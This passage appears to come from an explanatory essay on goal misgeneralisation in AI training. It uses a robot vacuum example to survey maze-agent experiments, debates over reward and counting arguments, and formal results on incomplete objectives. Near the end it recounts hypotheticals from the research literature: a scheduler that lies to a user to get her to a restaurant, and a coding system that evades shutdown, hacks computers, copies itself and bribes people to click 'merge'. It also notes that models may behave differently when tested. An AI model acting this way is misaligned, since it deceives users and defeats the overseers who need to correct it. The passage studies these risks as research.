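Another way to look for a goal is to change something inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Mini and colleagues did this with the mouse that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. About halfway through, the mouse's 3.5-million-parameter network represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called activations. The researchers moved the cheese and found eleven channels in which the high activations moved with it.

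They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations in those eleven channels with ones from another maze. If the channels mainly carry the cheese's position, the swap should change the network's move only when the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, when the cheese was elsewhere, the swap changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the swap still changed it in 11%, so the channels carry some other information too.

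The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting a single activation in one channel to a high value, out of 32,768 activations at that point in the network. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

This control was only partial. The mouse was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top right corner, and it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese from small mazes, targeted each square in turn and calculated the typical probability of each step on the direct path there. This probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

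These channels would not satisfy Hubinger and colleagues, because the experiments don't show that the network searches through possible routes. It is also debatable whether the channels hold a goal or only a record of where the cheese is, since a vacuum cleaner that avoided plants would also need to track where the plants are. The steering experiment shows that the mouse tends to approach the place the channels mark, but that tendency could come from somewhere else in the network.

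A follow-up post, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studies mazes with several targets. It reports that the network selects a target mainly through strongly negative activations in regions of the maze, which become more positive as the agent collects things, rather than through separate channels for each target. Engineers who look in a robot vacuum's network for a separate part that handles the bag might therefore not find one.

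### Scepticism about inner goals

Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the common view that trained agents learn to pursue reward itself. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one. A vacuum cleaner of this kind would press on a scale that controls its reward instead of cleaning.

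Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward while steering towards grey patches, it becomes more likely to steer towards them again. The robot doesn't need a concept of reward for this to happen, so the process doesn't automatically give it the goal of getting more reward. Selecting robots for high reward doesn't guarantee that goal either, because it equally favours robots that pursue anything that always accompanies reward, including a full bag.

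Turner's argument is compatible with the example of the bag-filling robot, which pursues something that correlated with reward. But it counts against assuming that a robot will pursue the reward unless something goes wrong. Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment, such as the one used for CoinRun. He also says he had not analysed systems that start out as language models.

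Commenting on Turner's post, Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to do the task, so training will tend to select for it. He thought training would plausibly favour the task only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice. They do match during training in the standard vacuum example, so training there doesn't favour pursuing reward over doing the task. Someone who co-wrote the paper that introduced the robot replied that its argument already relied on Turner's point, and that calling the reward an "objective" was a choice of words. The post *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that Turner's claim fails even for the methods he limits it to, because training can produce a network that itself runs a learning algorithm.

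In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject what they call goal realism, the view that an AI's goal is a real thing inside it that explains its behaviour. They instead favour goal reductionism, in which a trained system has many learned habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is a label people may put on the resulting pattern. They doubt that training would produce a separate "goal slot" whose contents one could swap, because networks trained as a whole for a particular task generally do better than ones built from reusable parts.

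They also argue that we might learn little about a system's behaviour from its explicit inner objective. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's behaviour depends on the proposals as well as the scores. Given enough proposals, it might pick one that the classifier wrongly rates as low-risk, such as having staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating.

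The same could happen in a vacuum cleaner with a planner. If the planner only ever proposes routes across the floor, the robot will never empty a pot, even though it scores every route by the predicted contents of the bag. If the planner proposes millions of strange routes, the robot may choose one that it wrongly predicts will fill the bag, and end up with an empty bag. This is a good reason not to treat a represented objective as a full account of what a robot will do, and it fits Hubinger and colleagues' doubt about search.

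Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but if the small black dots in the air are usually flies, snapping at any small black dot would feed it equally well. Fodor concluded that natural selection can't determine whether the frog is aiming at flies or at black dots. Belrose and Pope reply, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, that the frog has no precise inner aim to determine. In their view, training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

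Belrose has since described this attack on goal realism as a fallback. Their main target was the counting argument, according to which training will probably produce bad goals because so many bad goals fit the data. They think this argument fails whether or not inner goals are real.

Accepting reductionism does not make the plant safer. Customers are likely to own plants even if the training homes had none, so the designers still need to know what the robot will do with soil, whatever they call the cause. The steering experiments on the mouse support each side only partly. One edit could redirect the mouse, as you would expect if it had a goal slot, but the edit worked unevenly and other parts of the network did some of the same job. Brown and Young's finding that maze agents choose consistently between unfamiliar objects fits both views, because it describes behaviour.

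The two views lead to different predictions about how the robot would behave in homes unlike any in training. A robot with a good planner and an objective of filling its bag might knock a packet of flour off a shelf to vacuum up the flour, even if it had never done anything similar. A robot with a set of habits would be more likely to leave the packet alone and vacuum up whatever looked like the dust and soil it had picked up in training.

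## Which objective training tends to produce

The bag-filler and the cleaner earn the same reward in homes without plants, so which one training produces must depend on the inductive bias of the network and training method. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on this bias, because the other conditions they list, varied training and a proxy that matches the goal, are common in complex tasks.

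### Why a full bag might be easier to learn

If the robot has a gauge that weighs its bag, its objective could be a number it already receives. Dust on the floor is harder to track because the camera shows only the nearest part of the floor. The robot would have to recognise dust, remember the rooms it has left and estimate how much remains.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that an objective needs a shorter description when it relates directly to the system's inputs. They also expect that several wrong objectives will usually be simpler than any right one, because there are more wrong ones. This matters because training tends to favour simple solutions. Engineers sometimes add an explicit penalty on the weights, and networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even without one.

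Which objective is simpler depends on the robot. A robot with no gauge but a good camera pointing at the floor might represent dust on the floor more easily than dust in the bag. Belrose and Pope also point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024) that "simple" may just mean "has a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes". In that case, calling an objective simple only repeats the claim that training is likely to produce it. We need evidence about which objectives real networks learn most easily to avoid this circular reasoning.

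A proxy may also give more frequent feedback than the intended objective. If the designers score the robot only at the end of a 25-minute run, it gets one number, while the gauge rises every few seconds. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues call such a proxy "denser" than the intended objective, and suggest that this may be why their agent learned to hoard keys. They did not test this by varying how often the agent found keys or opened chests. For the vacuum cleaner, the proxy loses this advantage if the designers reward each gram of dust as it leaves the floor.

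They also cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when their designers train them on a proxy reward. That shows a proxy can be useful, but not that an agent trained on the true reward will adopt one by itself.

A proxy may also save the robot computation. Hubinger and colleagues describe the choice of a proxy as "pre-computation". Training finds a quantity that correlates with the reward, and the robot then only has to maximise that quantity. A robot that pursued the intended goal directly would have to work out, in each home, how the things it can observe and change affect that goal, and it might make mistakes.

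Suppose driving now takes time and both robots have the same slow chip. The bag-filler only has to predict its gauge, so it can compare many routes and wastes, say, one minute of a 25-minute run. The cleaner has to predict the state of the whole floor, so it compares fewer routes and wastes five minutes. At 2 g a minute, the bag-filler removes 48 g of floor dust and the cleaner removes 40 g. Training would then favour the bag-filler outright, even though the reward is correct.

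Adding a few plants would not reverse this. Even if the bag-filler removed no floor dust in homes with a plant, its average score would still be higher as long as fewer than one home in six had a plant. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that an imperfect proxy can improve performance if it leaves the system more computing power for planning. They expect the pressure towards proxies to be stronger in complex environments, where there are more proxies to choose from and more to pre-compute. A penalty on computing time could therefore make planners less likely to develop, but make any that did develop more likely to have a proxy objective.

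Finally, the network might learn the proxy before the intended objective, because training adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which has to improve performance given what the network can already do. A part of the network that links the bag to the state of the floor is useful only once another part can predict how driving and suction affect the bag. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a planner might therefore become good at pursuing a proxy first, and only later, if at all, acquire the intended objective. In homes without plants, a robot that is good at filling its bag already gets the highest score, so training does not reward the later step. But the argument assumes that the network works out the state of the floor from the bag. It would not apply to a network that predicted floor dust directly from the camera.

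### The comparison with evolution

Both papers illustrate these pressures with the evolution analogy. The things people mostly care about, such as food, love and community, went along with survival and reproduction in our ancestors' environment, and they were much easier to pursue directly than the spread of genes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see a reason to avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Real children avoid it without this calculation because it hurts.

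The comparison with human evolution fits the robot vacuum only in part. Early humans couldn't observe DNA or infer how their actions affected their genetic fitness, so an aim of spreading genes would have required an inborn model of both. The robot's intended goal is much easier to observe, since the dust is on the floor in front of its camera. Evolution also specified the brain indirectly, through DNA, whereas training sets the network's weights directly. Human evolution shows that a selection process can produce proxy goals, but it doesn't show how likely the robot is to learn one.

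### The counting argument

Even if nothing favoured the bag in particular, a wrong objective might be likely because there are so many of them. For the vacuum cleaner, the argument goes like this:

1. Many objectives would make the robot clean well in the training homes.
2. Only a few of them are what the designers intended.
3. Training does not favour the intended objectives over the others.
4. The robot has therefore probably learned a wrong one.

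The first premise restates the unidentifiability problem, and it clearly holds in homes without plants. The second is also plausible, although the designers might accept several slightly different versions of "less dust on the floor". Most of the dispute is about the third.

We can't infer much from the number of objectives that fit the training record unless we know which ones training favours. Suppose ten objectives fit and one is intended. If training is equally likely to produce each of them, the chance of getting the intended one is 10%. If training is 20 times as likely to produce the intended objective as each of the others, the chance rises to 20/29, or about 69%. If it is instead 20 times as likely to produce the objective of filling the bag as each of the others, the chance of getting the intended one falls to 1/29, or about 3%.

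### Belrose and Pope's objection

Belrose and Pope were criticising a narrower use of the argument by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. He applied it to scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its designers' aims while planning to pursue its own. The bag-filler deceives nobody, but the reasoning from "more numerous" to "more likely" is the same, so the objection applies here too.

"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" shows that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. There are vastly more ways to overfit than to learn the real pattern, so a counting argument predicts that networks will nearly always overfit.

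One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each. Almost every table of answers that gets the 992 training problems right gets most of the others wrong, yet the trained network generalised to new problems. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that fit their training data but failed on other data by rewarding bad performance outside the training set. Many of these had weights close to those of a good network, but ordinary training did not produce them.

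This is strong evidence that training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data, but weaker evidence that it picks the intended objective. The addition network had to handle new problems of the same kind, and a bag-filler could likewise clean a thousand new homes without plants. Its fault appears only in a different kind of home, such as one with a plant. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test data look fairly different. But when there is a plant, the two objectives call for different behaviour, and the agents that ran past the coin or went to the empty corner of the maze show that good performance in training can fail to carry over to such cases.

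The comparison with overfitting also has to account for the years engineers spent developing networks and training methods that generalise well. Their success doesn't show that the original worry was foolish. Designers don't yet have a method that reliably selects the intended goal, and they can't assume they will find one as easily.

Carlsmith also offers a "hazy" version of the argument, which does not assume that every objective is equally likely. On this version, if there are many ways to get a wrong objective, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope reply that a hazy argument for overfitting would have sounded just as reasonable. The hazy version is a fair reason to test the robot vacuum with plants, but it doesn't provide a probability that the robot will fail.

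### What exactly are we counting?

Another difficulty is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, the probability that a random line across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

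If we divide probability evenly among possible objectives, the result also depends on how we list them. If the options are "clean floor", "full bag" and "warm motor", "clean floor" has a one in three chance. If we split "full bag" into "heavy bag" and "bag with no empty space", that chance falls to one in four, although the robot is the same.

A commenter on the post objected that nearly every reasonable way of dividing the possibilities would still leave friendly goals as a tiny share. The author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would produce one with legs, but it isn't that hard for a selection process to produce legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the further the count is from how training works.

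That seems right for the vacuum cleaner, and the reader's point is a reason not to assume that training will produce the intended objective. But the company would learn more by finding out which objectives its own training method favours, and experiments with agents in mazes show how it might do that.

### Colour against shape

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. If the designers had wanted the agent to seek lines, this was goal misgeneralisation.

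Brown and Young found the opposite. Across 108 agents and 276 test environments, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. The studies differ in several ways that could affect the results.

| | Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in training | Yellow line | Mainly a yellow line, in pure colours | Black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring |
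| Main test | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or a red, green or blue line | Every pair of 24 objects |
| Maze | 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares | 5 × 5 squares | 8 × 8 squares |
| Image the agent receives | 64 × 64 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| Stronger feature | Colour | Depends on the colours and the random seed | Usually shape |

In the first study, the agent may not always have seen both objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the picture to 64 × 64 pixels made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow. The researchers redrew the objects and used a small maze where both stayed visible. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so visibility can't be the whole explanation.

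The researchers then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. If the agents had been following only colour, green should have been no more attractive than red.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to the agent's visual input, which consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow light is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line shows up in both the red and green grids, and an agent can learn to find it in either. An agent that relies on the red grid has trouble detecting a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both and tends to choose the line.

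To test this explanation, they trained new agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice here accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the grid an agent relied on explains much, but not all, of its apparent preference for colour. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which the grids alone don't explain.

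The training colour also mattered. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids. When the agents then had to choose between a white gem and a yellow line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred the gem. A yellow line looks the same as a white one in the red and green grids, which may be why so few agents followed colour.

Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each use a single grid, so they don't overlap in this way. Their black objects are the same colour as the maze walls, which makes colour a poor way to find them, and agents trained on black objects went by shape instead. Brown and Young connect the general preference for shape with earlier findings about convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. But the other two studies used convolutional networks too, so that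 can't by itself explain why the results differ. The studies also differ in network layout, image size and choice of colours, and the comparison doesn't show which mattered most.

Even in Brown and Young's study, agents didn't always prefer shape over colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly attracted to diamonds.

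These results count against the third premise of the counting argument as a general claim, because training clearly favoured some features over others. But they give no reason to expect training to favour the feature the designers want. For the vacuum cleaner, the choice of sensors could matter as much as the choice of reward. The designers might be wondering whether the robot learned "clean floor" or "full bag" when it had learned to respond to the current drawn by its brush motor.

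### Earlier goals and the order of training

Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then another, for 3 million steps each, and the first goal clearly affected the agents' behaviour even after the second stage. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross was still strongly attracted to blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses.

When the goals in the two training stages shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught the agent less about the new one. For example, when an agent that had already learned to reach one red object then trained on a red cross, it became more attracted to red but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. When the goals shared no feature, the order had no strong effect.

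A vacuum cleaner could show the same pattern. Suppose it first trains in homes with pale floors and dark dust, and learns to seek dark patches. It then trains in other homes, where the dust is also dark but has a distinctive texture. Seeking dark patches still works, so the robot may learn little about texture. Later, it might mistake a dark rug or the soil in a plant pot for dust. If it had learned to recognise the texture first, it might have done better with the same total amount of training.

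### Predicting preferences with latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also developed a method, "latent policy gradients", that predicts an agent's preferences from the sequence of goals it trained on. The method doesn't simulate the agent's 4.8 million weights. It represents each agent by ten numbers, *w*, as many as there are colours and shapes in the study. The value of an object is then

$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot S w$$

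Here φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The matrix S describes how readily agents learn each feature and how learning one feature affects the value of the others. An agent alone in a maze with the object reaches it with probability $e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$, so the agent is more likely to reach an object with a higher value $v$.

The method treats training on a goal φ_g as a series of small changes to *w* that make reaching the goal more likely. If training continues until the changes stop, the result is

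$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-v_{\text{old}}(\phi_g)}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi_g$$

Training raises the value of the goal to a fixed level, 1/τ, and divides the increase among the goal's features. Features that are easier to learn get a larger share. If earlier training has already given the goal a high value, only a small increase remains, so a new feature gets little of it.

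The next table applies this formula with the S and τ that Brown and Young fitted to their data. For simplicity, all values start at zero and each stage runs until they stop changing. The results are predictions of the formula, not measurements of trained agents.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross shape | Value of diamond shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
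| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The formula reproduces several patterns from the experiments. The agent trained on a red cross values shape more than colour, while the one trained on a red diamond values colour more than shape. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, the value of the cross shape falls from 0.97 to 0.36. If it trains on the red cross first, the cross shape keeps most of its value.

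### How accurate are the predictions?

For this part of the study, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. The 89.73% accuracy described earlier comes from all 298 agents, not just the 108, and leaves out pairs where an agent's choices were nearly even. It is the accuracy of predicting some of an agent's choices from its others, which is easier than predicting all of them from the agent's training history, the task for latent policy gradients.

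The method picked the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut pairs. Accuracy was 79.03% when the researchers considered only the relative preference between the two objects, leaving out runs in which the agent reached neither. Both figures come from the data they used to fit the method, so they may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

The researchers also held out a quarter of the training sequences at a time and measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where zero would be a perfect match. The mismatch was 0.153 on the held-out sequences, almost the same as the 0.151 on the data used to fit the method. Treating every outcome as equally likely gave 0.368. A version of the method that ignored the first stage of training gave 0.207, so the agents' earlier goals helped to predict their choices. A version that ignored only the order of the stages gave 0.155, so order made little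 difference on average, although it had a large effect in some cases.

Brown and Young fitted the method only to single-stage agents, but it also made useful predictions about two-stage training. Its mismatch was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for treating every outcome as equally likely. This is encouraging for designers who want to predict a training plan's effects before trying it.

The method would be much harder to apply to a robot vacuum. It assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and in the mazes the researchers knew every feature in advance because they had drawn the objects themselves. With the vacuum, somebody would first have to think of "dust in the bag" as a feature separate from "dust off the floor". The company would also need many robots with different training histories to fit the method, and would have to test them in homes where one feature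 can occur without the other.

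## Language models, and why greater capability can make the failure worse

The harm a robot's learned objective does depends on how skilfully the robot pursues it. A robot that has learned to fill its bag could empty the soil from every plant pot in the house if it drives and digs well, but would do little damage if it kept getting stuck. Some researchers therefore expect goal misgeneralisation to become more dangerous as AI systems improve. Much of their concern is about language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which can do far more than the agents in the maze games.

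### A clumsy bag-filler and a skilled one

Suppose two bag-fillers, each with a 25-minute battery, work in the homes from the earlier calculations, which have 60 g of dust on the floor. Some homes also have a pot with 500 g of soil. The clumsy robot spends half its time bumping into furniture and finds only one in ten of the pots. The skilled robot wastes no time and finds every pot. Once either robot reaches a pot, it stays there until the battery runs out.

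| | Clumsy bag-filler | Skilled bag-filler |
|---|---|---|
| Floor dust removed in a home without a plant | 25 g | 50 g |
| Average floor dust removed in a home with a plant | 22.5 g | 0 g |
| Pots raided in 100 homes with a plant | 10 | 100 |

The designers test in homes without plants, where the skilled robot looks twice as good as the clumsy one. But if more than about 53% of customers have plants, the skilled robot removes less floor dust on average. It also takes soil from ten times as many pots, regardless of how many customers have plants.

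Even greater skill could get the floor clean again. A robot that vacuumed three times as fast would empty the plant pot in about 8 minutes, killing the plant, and then clean the whole floor in another 10. Greater capability can therefore improve some results, but it does nothing to protect things the robot's objective leaves out.

### Better predictions with the same wrong objective

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes this argument about an agent that plans with two learned models. The transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the next state from the previous state and the agent's action. The reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts the reward in that state. PlaNet, one such agent, generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines its plans towards the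 better ones.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's reward model is based on the weight of the bag, and its transition model wrongly predicts that the nozzle can't lift soil. Any plan that involves the pot then has no predicted reward, so the robot cleans the floor. The engineers notice that the robot is bad at predicting what the nozzle can lift, and train it to predict this better. It now correctly predicts that it can collect 20 g of soil a minute from the pot, so it goes straight there.

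Ngo and colleagues conclude that a better transition model would probably reduce capability failures but could make goal misgeneralisation worse if the reward model has a systematic bias. Work that normally improves generalisation might therefore fail to help or even do harm.

The argument assumes that the reward model stays biased while the transition model improves. More varied training could correct both, for example by including homes where raiding the pot reduced the robot's reward. The argument is also harder to apply to a single network that turns observations directly into actions, because such a network has no separate reward and transition models. Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how far such networks plan towards goals they represent internally.

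### When an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps optimising an incomplete objective will eventually leave people worse off than they were when it started, with no limit on how much worse.

In their model, the state of the world *s* is a list of L attributes that people care about. People's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Limited resources impose a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the robot reaches that limit, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

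Under Theorem 1, if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score better.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the scores for these four goals, and the sum of the squared scores can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The table follows the system from an invented starting point, assuming that no score can fall below zero.

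| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the system's objective | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first everybody gains, because revenue and engagement start so low. After the second row, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each gain on the objective. The last step adds only about 0.1 to the objective but lowers overall utility by nearly 2. A less effective optimiser that stopped at the second row would have given its designers the best result available.

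Theorem 2 covers cases where utility can fall without limit. It requires that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough, and that for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. The second condition roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy it.

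Strictly, this is a result about reward misspecification, since people give the robot its objective. But the proof doesn't depend on where the objective came from, so it would also apply to a learned objective that ignored something people value. The proof does assume that the robot keeps optimising a fixed objective as far as it can, which a robot with the bundle of habits that Belrose and Pope describe might never do.

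The result also depends on whether the attributes compete for resources. The bag-filler with the 60-minute battery has time for both the pot and the floor, so the floor ends up clean even though a clean floor is not part of its objective.

### How a small error can become a large one

*Keys and Chests* showed an agent collecting something useful long after it had enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which valuing a means even slightly for its own sake is enough to ruin the result. The agent can stay in an intermediate state or go on to the real goal, which gives a reward of M but is followed by a very long spell in a state with no reward. Suppose M is 100 and the agent's objective wrongly gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20, or 5, per step. If each visit to the goal takes 1,000 steps, including the spell afterwards, pursuing the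 goal earns an average of 0.1 per step. Staying put earns 5, so an agent that optimises this objective well never reaches the goal.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an objective would need to contain to be safe for a highly capable agent. They study objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. An untrained humanoid robot would probably just fall over, whatever its objective. A highly capable one could rearrange the world to suit an objective that had little to do with what people wanted. In their simplest case,

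$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(p_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

The left side is the amount of information the agent's objective contains about what people want. On the right, p_safe is the share of outcomes that are safe, V† is the probability people require for a safe result, and p_att is the chance that the agent can bring about any particular outcome. d_KL measures how far apart V† and p_safe are. The amount of information grows as p_att shrinks because nobody knows in advance which safe outcomes will be possible, so the objective must cover many alternatives.

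If one outcome in 100 is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and people want a 90% chance of safety, the objective needs at least 5.5 million bits. This is about 0.7 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. The objective is much larger in Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

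These figures rest on the strong assumption that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Under that assumption, a vacuum cleaner that learned to leave the fern alone would learn nothing about the cactus. Marklund and colleagues analyse a case where outcomes come in groups with the same value, and argue that the difficulty would probably remain. They also prove that an agent with suitably limited capability can do better than one that knows nothing, even with an objective that contains little information.

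### The restaurant scheduler and the "merge" button

Shah and colleagues use two hypothetical stories to show how capability could make a misgeneralised goal more harmful. In one, an AI system learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually meets her friends at restaurants, so it learns to book restaurants rather than arrange meetings where she prefers. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The system reminds her how much she misses the curry, then falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and she agrees to go to a restaurant.

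A simple booking program with the same fault would reserve a table, and Alice would cancel it. The scheduler does more damage because it can persuade her to go. Her preference for staying at home is available to the scheduler, so a lack of information is not the problem. The absence of a pandemic in training has the same effect as the absence of plants in the vacuum cleaner's training homes.

The other story is about a system that writes changes to software. Programmers compare its proposals, and their choices are used to train a reward model, which guides the system's training. They merge the good proposals into their code. The system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", and for a long time the best way to do that is to write useful software. As it reads the internet, it learns that it is a neural network and that researchers will shut it down if they catch it misbehaving.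 It then secretly hacks into other computers, runs copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click "merge".

Shah and colleagues call this story speculative and don't expect it to happen as written, though they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. The story also assumes that every click in training was deserved. If programmers sometimes merged bad code because it looked good, the feedback would have been partly wrong, and the system's failure would be partly due to reward misspecification.

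### Wouldn't a capable system understand what people meant?

One objection is that a system clever enough to carry out such plans would surely know that nobody wanted them. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, in response to arguments that AI will seek power over humanity. He accepts that goals may misgeneralise to some degree, but argues that as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments, the errors become fewer and less likely, much as they do in humans.

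Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests. It said no, because only opened chests earned points. It also rejected giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, even though he had told it to pursue a cure as its only goal. He adds that many examples of goal misgeneralisation depend on very simple systems, and that none involves an error nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe.

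Knowing what people want is different from acting on it. The agent that followed the anti-expert bot kept following it even though it could observe the penalties it received. GPT-4o's answers show what it says when someone describes the mistake. They are weaker evidence of what it would do as an agent working for many hours when nobody had pointed out the mistake.

The objection still has force for language models. The agent in Keys and Chests had only pixels and rewards, and nobody could tell it what the chests were for. A person can tell a language model to open chests, and the model has had a lot of practice at following such requests during training. A vacuum cleaner that understood "clean the floor and leave the plants alone" might never take soil from a plant pot. Broad training probably removes many crude errors, but the remaining ones may still be harmful. According to the *International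 AI Safety Report* (2025), evidence was mixed on whether goal misgeneralisation would become easier or harder to address as systems became more capable.

### Wouldn't people notice and correct it?

The robot vacuum's owner would probably notice soil missing from a plant pot and complain, and the company would retrain the robot. The plant would be lost, but the fault wouldn't spread far.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular correction can work in their model too. People choose a new objective at fixed intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most then. Utility rises at every step, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the interval between corrections. If the robot could destroy a large amount of something valuable for a tiny gain on its objective, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. People must also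 remain able to change the objective, which the system in the "merge" story prevents.

A system is harder to correct if it can tell when people are watching. Ngo and colleagues argue that penalising the misbehaviour people catch may teach a system to misbehave in ways they don't catch. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though it doesn't show that those models have misgeneralised goals.

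Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually fix any particular failure once they have found it, but can't list every possible failure in advance. Fixing failures as they appear is therefore a good approach when the early ones are visible and do little harm, but a poor one when the first serious failure is irreversible, as in the version of Tree Gridworld where the forest could not grow back.

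### Early examples in language models

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then usually fine-tune it by training it further on examples of good answers or on ratings of its own answers. To judge whether its bad behaviour is goal misgeneralisation, we need to know whether the feedback was correct, whether the model remained competent, and whether the behaviour fits some other goal.

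In 2022, Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic. They gave it a prompt with ten examples in which a computer evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking a user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had replied.

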